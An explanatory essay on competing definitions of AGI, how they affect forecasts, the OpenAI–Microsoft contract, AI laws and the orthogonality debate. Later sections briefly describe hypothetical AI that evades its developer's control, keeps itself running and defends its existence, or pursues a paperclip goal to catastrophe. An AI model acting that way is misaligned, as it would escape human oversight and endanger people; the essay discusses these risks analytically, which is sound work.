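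Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, have the least demanding definition. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks that mastering language leads to other abilities, because a model needs a good deal of knowledge about the world, as well as grammar, to predict the next word of any text. People are different, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. On his view, Astra could not have brought AGI, whatever its scores, because much weaker models already had it.

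Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues allow for the gaps that every person has. A lawyer who developed severe amnesia might also score zero for storing new memories and so fall short of full marks, but few people would conclude that she had no general intelligence. Her case favours Chen and colleagues' approach as an account of the ordinary concept. The stricter standard is more useful to an employer, who would want to know about the amnesia.

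The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One candidate is the simulated robot task in which Astra picked out the right tile but never managed to play it. Whether that example supports Walsh depends on whether playing a tile is a cognitive task. The definitions would treat even a purely mental example very differently. Chen and colleagues would consider it an ordinary gap, while under Burnell and colleagues' framework it would matter if it lowered a whole faculty below the human median.

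OpenAI's charter is stricter than the definition Brockman used. Brockman stressed Astra's skill at using a computer, which matters a great deal for office work because the model can use programs built for people. But the charter requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the leading models could not yet meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Much valuable work is also physical, such as turning patients over or laying bricks, so it would be hard for software without a robot to qualify unless the charter means only desk work.

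Better performance could allow AI systems to meet most of the definitions they now fail, but not the one that requires self-chosen goals. An agent that did twice as much office work would still be pursuing its user's goals. To meet that definition, developers would have to build a system that chooses its own goals, which most customers have little reason to buy.

### Adding agency and a body to the score

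The test by Hendrycks and colleagues makes it possible to put a number on what agency and a body would change. They did not make the following calculation. Suppose that motor skill and self-directed action became an eleventh and a twelfth domain, with the same weight as the original ten, and that a language model scored zero on both. Each domain would then be worth a twelfth of the total. GPT-5 earned 57 of the original 100 points, so it would now have 57 out of 120:

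57 / 120 = 47.5%

| | Original ten domains | Twelve domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 47.5% |
| A model with full marks on the original ten | 100% | 83.3% |
| A fully paralysed adult with full marks on everything else | 100% | 91.7% |

The change makes little difference to GPT-5, which falls far short of AGI either way. It matters much more for a model that scores full marks on the original ten domains and zero on the new ones. That model would be an AGI by the first test but would score only 83 per cent on the second. Giving the new domains less weight would raise its score, but it would still fall short of full marks as long as those domains counted for anything.

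As the last row shows, adding motor skill in this way would mean that a mathematician who lost all movement no longer counted as generally intelligent, although a definition ought to include her. (The figure ignores the few points in the original test for a natural voice and for moving a mouse.) Lowering the pass mark to 90 per cent would include her and still exclude the model, but the model would then fail only because it scored zero in two domains. If only one of the new domains were added, it would score 100 out of 110, or 90.9 per cent, and pass.

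Self-directed action raises the same difficulty. Laplane's patients, who could do tasks set by others but hardly started anything on their own, would lose up to a twelfth of their score. Someone who regards initiative as part of intelligence might accept that result, but the mathematician's result is much harder to accept.

A zero for either domain is also too harsh for some of the systems of late 2026. Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of its attempts with simulated robot arms. If that counted as its score for motor skill, a version with full marks on the original ten domains would reach about 85 per cent. Nobody has an equally simple figure for self-directed action, and an examiner would first have to decide whether an agent started by a timer deserves any credit.

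### A proof that no person had found

Chen and colleagues' third and highest level of evidence is revolutionary scientific discovery, and in February 2026 they did not credit the leading models with it. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether solutions to the equations for the flow of liquids and gases always stay smooth in three dimensions. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then translated it into computer-checkable form and verified it.

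The result is superhuman in the sense that mathematicians had tried for decades and failed. It is less clearly revolutionary, because people had already written down the equations, seen why the question mattered and stated exactly what would count as an answer. A revolution in science often changes the questions, as Darwin's work did in biology. On a looser reading, answering one of the most famous questions in mathematics is enough, and Chen and colleagues' third level seems intended for achievements of about this size.

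The proof also came from an internal OpenAI model, not from Astra, the system Brockman and Huang were praising. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the combined abilities of several AI systems. Marcus and Brundage set a similar condition for their bet, ruling out the use of ten completely separate systems for the ten tasks. OpenAI describes the internal model as more capable than Astra, so it could presumably hold a conversation and pass examinations too. If so, there is evidence at all three levels for a single system, although outsiders had much less opportunity to test it than to test Astra.

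The proof strengthens a verdict that Chen and colleagues had already reached, since they didn't require superhuman evidence. It should have more effect on sceptics who doubt that these systems are original. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. He could hardly say that the internal model only does what he could do, but he might still say it lacks a creative spark, since creativity can include choosing the problem. Someone who requires self-chosen goals or a body has no reason to change their mind about either model, because a system can solve a problem posed by others without having its own goals or a body.

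### Learning on the job

Some of the disagreement about Astra would remain even if everyone accepted the same definition, because people also disagree about what it can do. For example, they dispute whether a model can keep learning after its developers finish training it.

The interviewer in Stratechery suggested that AGI might mean a model that learns continuously, and noted that agents had become far more useful once they could write things down. Brockman replied that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a written notepad is a detail. He thinks the important question is whether it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He was surprised by how much notes had helped the models.

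Part of this dispute is about definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues think an external memory hides a missing ability, so a model that keeps excellent notes could still lose marks, while Brockman would judge the whole system by its behavior. But whether the notes work is a factual question. Huxiu reports that Astra invented notations in the ARC games but discarded them after use, and could not build on them from one task to the next.

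Notes can also hinder a model. Brockman said that OpenAI had spent much of the year writing instructions telling its models how to do things, and that a number of these now made Astra's work worse. Presumably the instructions reflected what people knew when they wrote them, and the new model could find better methods on its own. This shows that adding notes doesn't necessarily make a model more skilled, though a model may still be able to learn from notes it writes itself.

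A fair test would give an agent the same job for several months, with and without its notes, and measure whether it made fewer mistakes in the last month than in the first. If it improved only with its notes, Brockman and Hendrycks would agree on how the agent performed but could still disagree about whether to credit the model with the improvement.

### How often it has to succeed

Reliability is also partly a factual question. Huxiu reports that the length of task GPT-6 could handle alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent. If those figures are right, the kind of curve that METR fits to its results implies that GPT-6 would succeed 95 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from two data points, but an employer would care about it much more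 than about the 12-hour figure.

How reliable a general intelligence must be is a matter of definition. Chen and colleagues allow for mistakes, since people make them too. OpenAI's charter implies a much stricter standard, because a worker who ruins every fifth job is rarely worth employing. Marcus treats robustness as the central question about Astra. He also made a factual prediction, that it would struggle with open-ended work, and Epoch AI's tests of office work have supported it so far.

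The same event can therefore count for or against a system, depending on the definition. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he told Roytburg he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". That is a failure of autonomy by the charter's standard. It is also a failure of ability if he had to correct the model's mistakes, because he then supplied some of the intelligence the job required. If he only typed passwords and approved each step, the model may have had the ability to move the playlists itself.

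## What the choice changes in forecasts, contracts, laws and arguments about risk

Until April 2026, a ruling that OpenAI had built AGI would have ended some of the payments it owed Microsoft. Forecasters and lawmakers also have to define general intelligence, or something close to it, before they know which systems will meet the definition. The amount of agency or bodily skill they require can change a forecast by years or determine which systems a law covers.

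### Two forecasts and a model car

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about the arrival of general AI. The easier one, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put to its users, requires a single piece of software to do four things:

- pass a fairly easy typed version of the Turing test;
- score at least 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
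- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The harder question omits the word "weakly". The betting site Manifold lists its criteria in a copy titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The software must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and are trying to identify it as a machine. It must average 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, "when equipped with appropriate actuators".

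The car task tests whether software can control a body, but the software doesn't need a body of its own. It would still qualify if engineers connected it to robot arms for the test and then removed them. Neither question requires self-directed action, since an examiner sets every task.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a single estimate for each question:

| Date of the estimates | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
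|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

In early December 2026, Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open, with an estimate of 15 April 2030. These forecasts have wide ranges. When the estimate was November 2030, Metaculus gave a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

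Robotics can't account for the whole gap, because the harder question also has a stricter Turing test and two written tests that the easier one lacks. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a sample of questions from one of those written tests and found errors in 57 per cent of those on virology. A system that knew virology well could therefore score below 75 per cent.

The forecast date for weakly general AI hardly changed over the year, though AI improved a great deal. This may be partly because of the limit on practice exams. Developers now train models on so much of the internet that few could show a model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. A model could be far better at mathematics than any school student and still not meet that criterion. The forecast date for the harder question moved about two and a half years closer, which fits language models' rapid progress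 at controlling robot arms.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and the estimate was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the estimate for a general AI that can build the model car. In the October 2025 figures, superintelligence comes almost three years before the AI that can build the car. Different people answered the different questions, and adding two medians doesn't give a proper forecast. But the dates are consistent only if many forecasters think a system could be superintelligent before it could assemble the model car.

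### Tasks or occupations

A survey of AI researchers found that wording can affect forecasts even more than adding a robot. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

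| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The dates for a 50 per cent chance are 69 years apart, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task that a surgeon does, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing the surgeon's job. For both questions, people were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it, so reluctant patients can't explain the difference.

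The order of the questions may explain some of the gap between the two dates. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case probably made them more cautious. In the 2022 survey the two dates were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. The gap has since shrunk to 69 years, which is still very large.

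Both wordings cover physical work, and neither mentions whether machines choose their own goals, so the disagreement about agency and embodiment can't have caused the gap. The gap is a reason for caution with any forecast of AGI, because a small change of wording moved the date by much more than the car requirement did on Metaculus.

Some newer surveys describe possible futures instead of using the term AGI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a panel of experts three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. On average, the experts expected that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. Such forecasts are easier to interpret because everyone has read the same descriptions, but they can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

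### Legg's minimum and Hassabis's physicist

DeepMind's Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both define AGI by cognitive ability, but they set different standards. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. His "full AGI" also matches the most exceptional human thinking, such as developing a new theory in physics. According to the news site Digg, on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional figure.

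Hassabis requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years.

Hardly any physicist of 1911 could have passed Hassabis's test. It is a good test of originality, because the system could not have read the answer, but it leaves open how much self-direction AGI needs. Einstein chose to work on gravity himself, so examiners who told the system to look for a new theory of gravity would be doing part of what he did.

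The forecasts are surprisingly close given how different the standards are. Legg thinks minimal AGI is more likely than not within about 13 months, and Hassabis expects AI to meet a far more demanding standard by late 2028 or 2029. If both are right, AI would go from thinking like a typical person to thinking like Einstein in perhaps one or two years, and the choice between their definitions would matter only during that time. Whether general intelligence requires a body would remain a separate question, since neither standard includes one.

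### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

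OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle such a dispute. Fortune's summary, for example, describes AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a person. This drops the charter's requirement of autonomy, leaves out the physical work that the charter's wording could cover, and lowers the standard from beating people to matching them. Lawyers for either company could have contested any of these differences, with a great deal of money at stake.

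In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a profit threshold for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this threshold as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

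The number makes more sense as a contract term than as an account of intelligence, because it protected the investors from losing their rights before OpenAI could pay them back. The profit test requires neither agency nor a body, since a machine that only answered questions could pass it if enough people paid for the answers. But the wording refers to the *ability* to generate the profits, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether a system that had not yet earned them qualified.

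In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. The agreement also reduced what depended on the panel's answer, and in April 2026 another agreement replaced the remaining triggers with dates:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
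| Whether the licence is exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the revenue payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer had any effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

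The companies had good reason to replace an expert panel's decision with a date, which requires no expert judgment. Under the October terms, the panel would have had to decide whether a system was AGI without a definition that the field accepted, and with large payments depending on its decision. The change also explains why Greg Brockman did not start a legal fight when he said in September 2026 that he thought AGI was here. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have threatened Microsoft's rights.

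### What the laws define

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't use the term AGI. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research before releasing them. It doesn't require goals, initiative or a body, so a model that only answered questions would qualify. It is closest to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI, because both emphasize breadth much more than a high level of skill.

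Regulators need something easier to check than generality. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a description. This test works well for language models but less well for robots. A model such as Helix 2.5, which turns camera images into movements, might fall outside the guidelines even if it could do every household chore, because it produces none of these outputs.

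Agency enters the Act in two other places. The Act defines an "AI system", a broader category, partly by its operating with "varying levels of autonomy", which means some independence from human involvement. This is such a weak form of agency that an ordinary spam filter has it. Autonomy matters more in the rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to create such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model after considering other criteria, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. So ability decides whether the rules for general-purpose models apply, and agency can help to decide how strict they are.

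California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), has a similar structure. It covers models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and defines catastrophic risk by what such a model might do. Giving someone expert help with a biological weapon requires only cognitive ability, but carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the developer's control requires agency.

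Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would go much further, outlawing both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Congress has not passed the bill, and in November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

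A ban on recursive self-improvement depends on agency, unlike the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, because a system has to act to build something. It doesn't have to choose its own goals, since a company could order it to build its successor. The difficult cases involve people and AI working together. OpenAI's "research intern", for example, works under human direction, but some of its work presumably helps to make the next model better. A ban on any AI that contributes to building better AI would cover the intern and probably a chatbot that helped an engineer find a bug. If the ban covered only a system that ran the whole process by itself, a company could avoid it by keeping a person in charge of one step. Lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work a system must do on its own initiative for the ban to apply.

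### One meaning of intelligence or two

Arguments about whether AI could destroy humanity also depend on what intelligence includes. The standard argument has two premises. The first is that AI may become far more intelligent than people, who would then lose control of it. The second, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

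The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the two premises use different senses of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given goal. General intelligence, the kind people have, also includes the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

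1. The prediction of superintelligence relies on general intelligence, because it starts from what people have and imagines a machine with much more of it.
2. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal and might conclude that paperclips aren't worth killing for.
3. If the premises use different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.
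4. If both use the same sense, at least one of them is false. A generally intelligent machine could not have just any goal, and a merely instrumental one would not surpass people in the way the first premise requires.

Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that the standard argument gives a good reason to expect a catastrophe from superintelligence.

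Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He mainly argues that a machine can think about its goal without giving it up. The paperclip machine might understand moral philosophy as well as any professor and use that knowledge to predict and persuade people. But when it considered changing its goal, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. "Intelligence" can then mean the same thing in both premises, a very broad ability to achieve goals, including the ability to reason about ethics.

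Häggström is right that the argument doesn't have to switch between meanings of "intelligence". A con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Müller and Cannon need the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would both understand moral reasons and act on them. Even philosophers who think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without having some motive to avoid it usually allow that other motives can outweigh it.

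A superintelligent system that did revise its goals would not be reassuring either. People who have thought hard about what to live for have sometimes chosen terrible goals. If general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals, as those who require self-directed action believe, a machine that had it might stop pursuing paperclips and choose a worse goal. Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection tends to improve goals, in machines as well as in people.

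Häggström's reply keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. The orthogonality thesis is only that a highly intelligent system *could* have a harmful goal. How likely that is depends on how developers train their systems, and we can't work it out from a definition of intelligence.

The first premise also combines a claim about cognitive ability with a claim about agency. People could build a system with far greater cognitive ability than their own and use it only as an oracle that answers questions. They might misuse its answers, but the system would not be pursuing a goal against them. Anyone who defines intelligence as cognitive ability alone therefore needs a further premise, that developers will turn such systems into agents. By 2026 that premise was easy to defend, because the leading companies were already selling agents. Someone who defines intelligence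 as the ability to achieve goals doesn't need the further premise, because the definition already includes agency. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" depends on separating cognitive ability from agency.

### Dangers that don't wait for AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues list several types of advanced AI besides AGI and point out that dangerous ones could arrive before or after AGI. The table uses their names and descriptions for these types and adds two final columns that apply the distinctions between ability, agency and embodiment.

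| Type | What it could do | Agency | Control of physical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Design and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Some | Yes, for production |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure | Yes | No |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Keep itself running, acquire resources and defend its existence | Yes, probably self-directed | Not necessarily |
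| Recursive AI | Do all the research needed to build a more advanced AI | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in almost every cognitive domain | No | No |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all work better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Yes |

Superintelligence can't arrive before AGI, because a system that greatly exceeds people in almost every domain has more than enough general ability. The other types are less closely tied to AGI. A cyberwarfare AI could work without being able to hear or to remember anything from one week to the next, as long as it kept track of its current attack. Such a system would be far from AGI if AGI requires full marks in ten domains. Replacement AI would probably arrive after AGI, because a system could match an educated adult's thinking and still be unable to lay bricks.

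A government that waited for AGI before acting could therefore act too late, and a stricter definition would lengthen the delay. If the definition required a body, a program that could shut down a power station would not qualify until it could also do physical tasks, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A power company deciding how to protect itself would do better to ask whether an AI system can get into its control room's computers, and whether the system will try if told to.
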